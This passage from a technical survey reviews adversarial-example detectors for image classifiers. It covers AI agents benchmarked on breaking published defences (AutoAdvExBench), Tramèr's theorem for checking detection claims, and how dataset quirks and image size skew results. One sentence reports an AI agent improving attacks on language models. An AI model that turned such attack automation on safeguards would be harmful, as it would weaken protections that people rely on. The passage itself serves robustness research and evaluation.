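Adapting an attack to each detector takes expert time, which helps explain why researchers often skip it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents can do this work in *AutoAdvExBench*. They started with nearly all the papers posted to a large research archive over ten years and ended up with 51 working implementations of defences against adversarial images. Some are detectors, and others train a more robust classifier or try to clean the image before classifying it. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course for comparison.

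The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within a budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It counts as successful if accuracy falls to less than half of its value on clean images. Carlini and colleagues split the work into four stages. For the best model in the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of real-world defences that got through each stage was:

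| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before any attack began. The agents struggled with old and poorly documented code, and none of them broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow software library. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agents never worked out how to repair them. Carlini and Wagner had to solve the same kind of problem for dropout uncertainty. Attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

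The scores rose quickly. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of those and 87% of the simplified ones. The scores probably understate what current agents can do, because these models are well over a year old and much of the difficulty lay in getting research code to run. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent improved existing attacks on language models until they outperformed all earlier ones, mostly by tuning and combining known methods.

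Anyone can easily verify an agent's successful attack by running the altered images through the defence. A failed attack provides little evidence about the detector unless a test shows that the attack is strong. Even so, for a few dollars per defence, an agent can make a first direct attack on a new detector before its designers publish a detection rate.

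## Whether detection is easier than classifying attacked images correctly

A detector only has to flag altered images, while a robust classifier has to label them correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier detection can be. A detector that withstands every change up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size. The classifier is far too slow to be practical, but readers can use the result to judge whether a claimed detection rate is believable.

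### Robust accuracy with detection

Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one system f, which answers each image with either a label or a flag. The system succeeds on an image x with true label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or a flag for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between two images and ε is the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which the system succeeds. For a clean photograph of a frog, the system must answer "frog" without a flag. For each permitted variant of the photograph, it may answer "frog" or raise a flag. If even one variant gets the label "cat" and no flag, the system fails on that photograph.

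Flagging a clean image counts as an error because a detector that flagged everything would otherwise score 100%. This makes the measure stricter than subtracting the joint success rate from 100%, which ignores false alarms. An ordinary classifier never flags anything, so its robust accuracy with detection equals its robust accuracy. It can therefore be compared directly with a system that includes a detector.

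Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that the measure does not penalize a system for flagging an image that has barely been altered, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Their example is a self-driving car that flags a slightly altered speed-limit sign instead of reading it, so a person has to step in.

Chen and colleagues tested the CCAT method on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. Its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%, and it flagged only 1.8% of clean digits. For 99.3% of the digits, however, at least one change of 0.02 or less, about 5 out of 255 brightness levels, caused it to flag the image. Chen and colleagues propose counting a flag as an error if the change is no larger than a chosen size, and reporting the result for a range of sizes. Setting that size to zero gives Tramèr's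 measure, and setting it to the largest change allowed gives ordinary robust accuracy.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at a distance of 8/255. Tramèr's theorem guarantees a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at 4/255, and with clean accuracy no lower than the detector's. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it returns a label, return that label.
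2. If it raises a flag, search all images within 4/255 for one that the detector doesn't flag, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector succeeds at 8/255 on a frog photograph x. An attacker changes each pixel value by at most 4 and submits the result, x̂. If the detector doesn't flag x̂, it must label the image "frog", because x̂ is within the 8/255 limit around x.

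If the detector does flag x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within 4 of x̂ and the detector doesn't flag x. The search may find a different unflagged image x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from the original:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

If a red value in x is 120, the attacker can raise it to 124, and the search then covers 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original. The detector succeeds on x at 8/255, so every unflagged image within that distance has the label "frog", and the classifier returns "frog" whichever one it finds.

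The proof also depends on counting flagged clean images as errors. If the detector were allowed to flag x, the search might find nothing.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets something like 011 and knows that an error has occurred. The receiver can correct the error by picking the nearest valid message, but only if just one bit was flipped. In the theorem, unflagged images correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby unflagged image corresponds to correcting the error.

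Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at 4/255 with the available training data, no detector trained on the same data can exceed it at 8/255. Limits that depend on computing time don't apply to detectors in this way, because the search may take impractically long.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at 4/255, Tramèr builds a detector that is equally robust at 8/255. The detector flags an image if the classifier gives any other image within 4/255 a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

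Suppose this detector fails to flag an image x̂ that is within 8/255 of the frog photograph x and has the label "cat". Then every image within 4/255 of x̂ also has the label "cat". This includes the image halfway between x̂ and x, which is within 4/255 of the frog photograph. Each failure of the detector at 8/255 therefore means that the classifier fails on the same photograph at 4/255.

A detector built from a robust classifier has lower clean accuracy than the classifier, because it flags every clean image that lies too close to a boundary between classes, including many that the classifier labels correctly. The detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it for 16/255 would label only about 74% of clean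 images correctly and would flag at least 20%.

Detection is therefore easier, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change. Classifiers from 2021 give a rough estimate of the benefit. Tramèr reports that one that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without outside data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. RobustBench lists 64.58% at 8/255 for the best such classifier from the same paper. The converse would turn the 79% classifier into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, a gain of about 14 points, but the share of clean images it answered correctly would fall from about 88% to 79%.

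Chen and colleagues built a practical version that gives up less clean accuracy. It runs ten steps of PGD to look for a nearby image with a different label, rather than checking every nearby image. It also searches a smaller area, within about 1.4/255 of the image. They chose this radius so that the detector flags about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. If the search were perfect, the classifier would need to withstand changes of only 6.6/255 for the whole system to withstand 8/255.

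Chen and colleagues compared this system with a similar robust classifier that flagged images with low confidence. They ran several attacks designed for each system on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted an image as lost if any attack succeeded. With perturbations of 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% for the first system and 50.0% for the second. At 16/255, it fell to 21.9% and 15.1%.

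*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a bigger effect from a search radius of 2/255. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 44.8% robust accuracy without flags and 63.4% with them. But when the researchers compared attacks on a network of the same kind with flags, the strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. If the 45.8% figure is right, the flags added only about one percentage point.

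### Checking published claims

Few detector papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can often estimate it. A system fails on an image only if it flags the clean version, misclassifies the clean version, or lets an attack through. Adding up the shares gives an upper limit on the error:

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error

The limit is pessimistic because it can count the same image twice, for example when the classifier mislabels a clean image that the detector also flags. Calculating the limit requires a false-positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so Tramèr couldn't derive a useful one for papers that report only an AUC.

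One of the CIFAR-10 detectors that Tramèr examined had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks that changed images by up to 4.0 in L2 distance, and flagged at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to at most 44%, so its robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier then exists with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 2.0. The best classifier he knew of had 10% at that distance.

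He examined 14 detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in this way. The CIFAR-10 detectors come from papers by Yin, Feinman, Miller, Raghuram, Roth, Lee and Li, each with colleagues, and from a paper by Ma and Liu. Ma and Liu's detector is the NIC method in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues.

| Detector | Distance | Robust accuracy with detection | Best known classifier at half the distance |
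|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2020) | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues (2017) | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
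| Li and colleagues (2019) | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

If the detector by Miller and colleagues really had 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, Tramèr's search would turn it into a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier known at the time had 30% at that distance, despite years of work by many groups. The result would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, which Miller and colleagues did not claim. It is much more likely that their attacks were too weak.

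The reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The exceptions were the detector by Roth and colleagues and one tested on ImageNet. According to Tramèr, the main reason for these improbable results is that most of the papers tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Stronger attacks had already broken many of the 14 by the time he wrote.

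Some claims were impossible for the simpler reason that the attacker was allowed to make very large changes. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8.9 in L2, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a 3 with an unmodified image of an 8, which no detector can recognize as an attack. Yet the reported rates for their detector imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%.

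The comparison is very different for certified methods, which prove for each image that no permitted change can succeed. A weak attack can't inflate their figures because no attack is involved. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes this as support for the factor of two, although the figures come from only one classifier design and one detector design.

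Palumbo and colleagues later applied the check to their own work. Their main system flags images near a class boundary and retrains on the unlabelled test images, including attacked ones, before producing its output. It reached 73.9% at 8/255, below the 79% that the classifier Tramèr used for comparison reached at 4/255. They present this as evidence that their evaluation was reliable.

### The November 2026 verifier

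Vashagh and Razavi-Far report all the figures needed to check their CIFAR-10 verifier. It flags 5.55% of clean images, the classifier it protects mislabels 7.02% of them, and 57.23% of successful attacks by detector-aware PGD at 8/255 get through. The estimate of its robust accuracy with detection is

100% − 5.55% − 57.23% − 7.02% = 30.2%

This implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. RobustBench doesn't list results at 4/255, but a classifier's robust accuracy can't fall as the budget shrinks, so today's best classifier has at least 73.71% at that budget. The verifier's claim is therefore believable.

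The estimate for the verifier is also unimpressive, because the same RobustBench classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 without any detector, more than twice as high. The RobustBench classifier's clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of the classifier the verifier protects, at 93.68% against 92.98%.

That classifier is much larger than the verifier, so a network of similar size is a fairer comparison. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used ResNet-18 for both their classifier and their verifier. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022 with 52.48% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 85.71% clean accuracy. With the verifier, clean accuracy is about seven points higher than this network's, before deducting false alarms, but robustness is considerably lower.

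The 30% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The formula applies the bypass rate to all images, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Applying the rate to those images alone gives 39.8% before deducting false alarms and at least 34.2% after.

However, they tested only targeted attacks, each aiming for one wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker who accepts any error can try all nine wrong labels on each image and needs only one to get through, so the true figure could be well below 30%. Their L2 attack got through 95.63% of the time, which brings the three deductions to more than 100%, so the formula gives no useful limit for it.

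### How much weight the check can bear

The theorem's classifier could never run in practice, because the number of images it would have to search has 2,932 digits. A sceptic could therefore say that a detector implies nothing surprising, since a classifier with unlimited computing time might be very robust anyway.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time in this way, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. Adversarial training already classifies 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack but fails on new ones. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses its unlimited computing time only when labelling an image.

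More recent work weakens this reply somewhat. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to train the classifier that leads RobustBench. The programs that generated these images had learned from CIFAR-10, so computing power partly replaced new photographs. But that computing power was used during training, and the theorem allows extra computation only after training. Tramèr also concedes that the check means less for certified methods, because with unlimited computing time one could certify any robust classifier by trying every permitted image.

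A second objection is that Tramèr holds papers to claims they didn't make, because he treats the detection rate against a few fixed attacks as an approximation of the rate against the worst possible attack. A paper that reports only its detection rate against ordinary PGD may be accurate, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. The check shows only that nobody should take such a rate as evidence of protection against every attack within the budget.

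The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison date from 2021 or earlier, and comparison with better ones would make some detection claims look less extraordinary. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the most robust model, but that figure measures accuracy only against AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the model reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place.

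Even with this progress, the three CIFAR-10 detectors that failed the check in L-infinity still fail it. Lee and colleagues' detector implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255. No listed classifier reaches either figure, even at 8/255. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, but no classifier in the top ten labels more than 95.23% of images correctly even without an attack.

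Further progress will probably be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's high-end processors. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because about one in ten no longer looked like its original class. A claim of much more than 90% for a detector at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier more accurate than people on these images.

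A claim that passes the check can still be false, particularly at small budgets, where ordinary robust classifiers do well. The original paper on Dense Layer Analysis reported that attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time at a budget of about 2.5/255. Allowing for 5% false alarms, that implies a robust accuracy of at most 82%, which passes the check because the classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 85% at 2/255. Yet Bryniarski and colleagues got past the detector 83% of the time at the claimed budget.

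The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which change one small area of an image as much as the attacker likes. Their size is usually the number of pixels in a single connected area, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one image has a five-by-five patch in the top left corner, and a second has the same patch plus another in the bottom right. Going from the clean image to the first changes a patch of 25 pixels, and so does going from the first to the second. But going directly from the clean image to the second requires a single square patch that covers both corners, and therefore all 1,024 pixels of the image. The proof depends on the triangle inequality, so detecting patches could be much easier than classifying patched images correctly, or no easier.

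## What small images and simple datasets do to the results

A detector can score well because of a quirk in the test images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that one detector worked on MNIST only because the edges of the images are black.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this detector, which uses principal component analysis to break images down into patterns of pixels, called components, and rank the components by how much they vary across the training set. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples contain more of the lowest-ranked components than clean digits do, and Carlini and Wagner saw the same difference when they repeated the experiment.

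They then traced the difference to pixels near the border, which are almost always exactly zero because the makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger black square. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack slightly brightens some border pixels, and even a small change there is easy to detect. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the same analysis found no detectable difference between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could probably avoid it by leaving the border unchanged.

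Several other detectors in the study also behaved differently on the two sets. The attacks in this table ignored the detector:

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A second network reading the pixels (two detectors) | 98% and 98.5% flagged | 70% flagged at 40% FPR |
| Principal components of the pixels | Clear difference, caused by the border | No detectable difference |
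| Principal components of inner layers (first stage) | 62% flagged at 37% FPR | 56% flagged at 40% FPR |
| Density of features | Detects the attack | Attacked image looks more normal than the original in 80% of cases |
| Uncertainty under dropout | 75% flagged | 95% flagged |

The density detector measures how close an image's inner features lie to those of training images with the same label. No threshold worked on CIFAR-10, because the attack moved most images closer to the training images. On MNIST, the detector was one of the best in the study. An attacker who targeted it had to increase the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner explain this difference by arguing that the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and that very similar simple classifiers already resist attacks on MNIST.

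Dropout uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so MNIST isn't always the easier test. Carlini and Wagner concluded that results on MNIST alone are not enough. They considered CIFAR a reasonable test of security but thought researchers might later need harder datasets, such as ImageNet.

### Does Fashion-MNIST share the weakness?

Fashion-MNIST also has a black background, but each product's longer side fills all 28 pixels. Most products therefore touch two opposite edges of the picture, so few pixels can be black in every image. The exact artefact that Carlini and Wagner found should be much weaker here.

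A related weakness probably remains. A Fashion-MNIST picture of trousers has a black strip on either side. FGSM with a budget of 8 would raise roughly half the pixels in those strips from 0 to 8 and leave the others at 0, because brightness can't go below zero. A clean catalogue picture is unlikely to have such a speckled background. This is an inference from how the dataset was built, not a measured result.

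Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) provide indirect evidence in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, which tests detectors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One detector, PixelDefend, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and flags images whose pixels are too improbable. Against PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25 out of 255), it caught 100% of the adversarial examples on Fashion-MNIST and 14% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with noise standing out against a plain background but blending into the texture of a photograph. PixelDefend caught only 11% of the CW examples on Fashion-MNIST, so a plain background seems to help little when the changes are very small.

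### Fashion-MNIST beside CIFAR-10

Feldsar and colleagues also proposed detectors that use simple models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, trained to imitate the neural network. An attack on the network should affect an imitator differently. One version flags an image if the two models give different labels, another if their class probabilities differ too much, and a third if the imitator has low confidence.

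They compared these three detectors with four earlier ones on 23 attack settings. They aimed for a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual rates ranged from 3.0% to 7.3%. The table gives the average detection rate among successful attacks.

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator gives a different label | 98.5% | 88.9% | 75.5% |
| Imitator gives different probabilities | 99.3% | 97.9% | 87.9% |
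| Imitator has low confidence | 99.4% | 97.8% | 82.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 99.3% | 62.4% | 39.2% |
| MagNet | 97.1% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| PixelDefend | 80.0% | 64.8% | 40.6% |
| Subset Scanning | 89.1% | 79.8% | 58.9% |

Every detector does worse on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, and worse again on CIFAR-10. The simplicity of the images also determines which detectors are possible. An imitator can learn from the raw pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but imitators that used raw pixels were too inaccurate on CIFAR-10, so Feldsar and colleagues had to give them the network's inner features.

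The averages hide large differences between attacks, some of which go the other way:

| Attack | Feature squeezing, Fashion-MNIST | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Different probabilities, Fashion-MNIST | Different probabilities, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 42.9% | 96.1% | 96.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepFool | 23.8% | 93.9% | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| JSMA | 70.9% | 74.8% | 98.7% | 82.8% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 65.5% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
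| PGD, budget 0.1 | 64.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Feature squeezing detects CW and DeepFool attacks, which search for small changes, much better on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Its low CIFAR-10 average comes mainly from attacks with large budgets. Feldsar and colleagues used budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, about three to ten times the standard 8/255.

Some of the differences between columns also come from the network rather than the images. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures come from one network design and the CIFAR-10 figures from another. When Feldsar and colleagues tested two designs on MNIST, PixelDefend averaged 98.4% on one and 80.0% on the other. A gap of 10 or 15 points between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 could therefore be due to the network.

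Results also depend on the detectors' settings. The original papers on feature squeezing and MagNet gave no settings for Fashion-MNIST, so Feldsar and colleagues had to choose them. They also could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results for feature squeezing, and they think this may be because they generated the attacks differently.

The article's best detector combines differing labels with low confidence, and it caught 98.7% of attacks on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the article gives 98.3%, but the F1 score and false-positive rate it reports imply about 93.3%, as does its other summary score. Even with the corrected figure, the drop from Fashion-MNIST to CIFAR-10 is small compared with the drops in the table.

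*RODEO* (2025) provides a newer comparison of MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, on the related problem of outlier detection. It trains a detector on one class at a time and tests whether the detector recognises images from the other classes as outliers under a 1,000-step PGD attack. On MNIST, the average score was 94.6%, and results for individual digits ranged from 91.2% to 97.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, the average was 87.2%, but the score was 98.4% for trousers and 71.4% for shirts, which look much like T-shirts, pullovers and coats in small grey pictures. An average over all ten Fashion-MNIST classes can therefore be much higher than the scores for the hardest ones.

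### What a hundred classes change

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so anything a detector estimates separately for each class is less reliable. For example, the typical error in a class average is √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance has to invert a covariance matrix, which records how every feature varies with every other. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to make a single class's matrix invertible if the network produces 512 features. The standard Mahalanobis detector avoids the problem by using one matrix for all classes, which assumes that the features of maple trees and motorcycles vary together in the same way.

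Classifiers also make more mistakes on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, the same network design reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. A detector that flags low-confidence inputs will therefore probably raise more false alarms on CIFAR-100.

The detector in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) matched or beat the standard methods on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and BIM, but did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 against CW and DeepFool. According to the paper, the likely reason is that the detector's covariance estimates become unstable with many features and classes. However, the attacks differed as well as the datasets, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

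Detectors that don't use class information should be less affected, and some evidence supports this. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* tested a detector that uses only the image. With a random forest as its decision rule, the detector caught every PGD example on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an F1 score of 95.2% on each. With logistic regression, a simpler rule, it missed 8.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 14.3% on CIFAR-100.

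### Eight detectors on four image sets

The eight-detector comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues included MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, and Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs measure 64 by 64 pixels and belong to 200 classes. These are the average detection rates for attacks computed on the classifier itself:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 53% | 46% | 49% | 31% |
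| LID | 76% | 67% | 59% | 46% |
| NSS | 77% | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Feature squeezing | 95% | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| MagNet | 79% | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| DNR | 67% | 27% | 34% | Not tested |
| SFAD | 90% | 52% | 50% | 35% |
| NIC | 100% | 79% | 86% | 100% |

Most detectors do best on MNIST and worst on Tiny-ImageNet. Some decline more than their detection rates show, because they also flag more clean images. NSS detected 48% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 45% on Tiny-ImageNet, but it is much less useful on Tiny-ImageNet. It flagged about 22% of clean images there, compared with 7% on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST.

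The attacks were also larger on MNIST, where the L-infinity budgets for FGSM, BIM and PGD started at 32 out of 255, compared with 8 on the other sets. Aldahdooh and colleagues used only one of these settings, FGSM with a budget of 32, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that setting, MagNet caught 100% on both sets, so much of its fall from 79% to 10% must be due to smaller attacks. Feature squeezing still had a large gap, catching 98% on MNIST and 33% on CIFAR-10.

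Image content can affect detection even when image size stays the same. SVHN's pictures of house numbers have the same dimensions as CIFAR-10's images, but against PGD with a budget of 8, MagNet caught 66% of attacked SVHN images and 0.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. House numbers tend to have smoother surfaces than animals and vehicles, so MagNet's autoencoders can probably reconstruct clean SVHN images more accurately, which makes added noise easier to detect.

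NIC is the exception to the general decline. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected 100% of adversarial examples in all 17 white-box and four black-box settings, at a false-positive rate of 10%. A deeper network gives NIC more layers to check, which might explain the improvement. But the rate was 100% even for images that had only been shifted and rotated, which is odd enough that it is worth checking the test for an artefact.

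### The same budget on a larger image

If an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is

8/255 × √n

where n is the number of values in the image. The length therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no single value changes more. Conversely, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows less change per value on a larger image:

| Image | Number of values | L2 length of a full 8/255 change | Even change allowed by an L2 budget of 0.5 |
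|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.9 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.3/255 |

The last entry is less than one brightness level, so rounding the image to whole numbers would erase it. The attacker could instead change about 11% of the values by one level each.

A larger image helps the attacker because more small changes add up, as in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so if the average weight were the same, a budget 49 times smaller would have the same effect. Networks for larger images usually have smaller weights, which reduces this advantage.

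A larger image can also help the detector. Suppose the attack leaves a faint regular pattern and the detector adds up the evidence from every pixel value. The pattern's contribution grows with the number of values, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number if the values are independent. The pattern would stand out seven times as clearly at 224 by 224 as at 32 by 32. The true gain is smaller because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar. An attacker can also cancel the gain by continuing to shrink the change.

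### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is too easy to detect and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's don't carry over to larger ones.

The experiments use a simple detector in which a Fourier transform describes how strongly an image contains fine and coarse patterns, and a random forest learns from that description to separate attacked images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught every AutoAttack example but missed 53% of the DeepFool examples and 43% of the CW examples, although all three attacks fooled the classifier every time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found a similar but smaller difference with an unrelated detector, whose AUC was 0.972 against AutoAttack and 0.888 against Square alone.

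To test the effect of size, the researchers shrank ImageNet photographs to 32, 64 and 128 pixels. The detector's F1 score against BIM rose with size, from 79% to 84% to 91%. Against DeepFool it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, and CW also remained hard to detect at every size. This is consistent with how the attacks work. BIM can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, so the total change can grow with the image, while DeepFool and CW search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

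Size isn't the only difference between the datasets, however. At 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack examples on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, tested the same kind of detector on full-size ImageNet photographs and reported a detection rate of 99.3% at 8/255. Its F1 score was only 87.1%, compared with 98.2% on CIFAR-10, which points to a problem with false alarms. If a test has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then

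FPR = 2 × TPR / F1 − TPR − 1

If the test set were half clean and half adversarial, the ImageNet detector would have flagged about 29% of clean images, and the CIFAR-10 detector about 4%. Large photographs were therefore harder for this detector than CIFAR-10 images, even at the perturbation budget that the critics consider too easy.

Smaller budgets widen the gap. The table gives the share of AutoAttack attempts that fooled the classifier and the share that also got past the image-only detector:

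| Budget | CIFAR-10: fools the classifier | CIFAR-10: also undetected | ImageNet: fools the classifier | ImageNet: also undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.6% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes each pixel value by only one level (1/255) often fails to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, the same change nearly always succeeds, and the detector performs about as well as chance. By the same formula, it flagged about 56% of attacked photographs and 55% of clean ones. The two classifiers differ in design and accuracy, so image size may not explain the whole gap. Still, an attacker has no reason to use 8/255 when 1/255 is enough, and a detection rate measured at 8/255 does not show how the detector performs at 1/255.

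Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's components separately. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the detector's F1 score was 94% and 91% against the two versions of Auto-PGD, but 60% against FAB and 64% against Square. Against an ordinary classifier, Auto-PGD leaves few images for the other components, so the full AutoAttack returns mostly Auto-PGD images, which are easier to detect. Reporting each component separately would make the benchmark more informative about detectors without changing the image set.

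### The case for small benchmarks

Datasets of small images can expose many bad detectors. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten of them using only MNIST and CIFAR-10. A quick test on CIFAR-10 can save researchers from testing a hopeless idea on large photographs, but it may occasionally mislead them, as NIC's better score on Tiny-ImageNet suggests.

Results sometimes agree across image sizes. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 and on the larger photographs of STL-10, with very similar results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught nearly all CW, DeepFool and JSMA examples. But the two datasets share nine of their ten classes, and Feldsar and colleagues considered STL-10 similar enough to stand in for CIFAR-10 when an attacker lacks the original training data. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of image.

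*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change. If that limit is known exactly, the detector provably flags every successful attack within its L2 budget, regardless of the dataset. The false-positive rate still has to be measured on each dataset. For the practical version of the detector, it rose steadily with the budget on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

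*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports high AUCs on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but a separate detector was trained for each dataset. The results show that the method works on all three, but not whether a detector trained on one would work on another.

### Moving a detector to another dataset

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) directly tests moving a detector from one dataset to another, though not on CIFAR. Its detector, SAEgis, protects a model that describes pictures in words. SAEgis identifies internal features that attacked images tend to activate and flags any image that activates too many of them. The experiments use two sets of ordinary photographs and one of medical images, choosing the features on one dataset and testing the detector on another.

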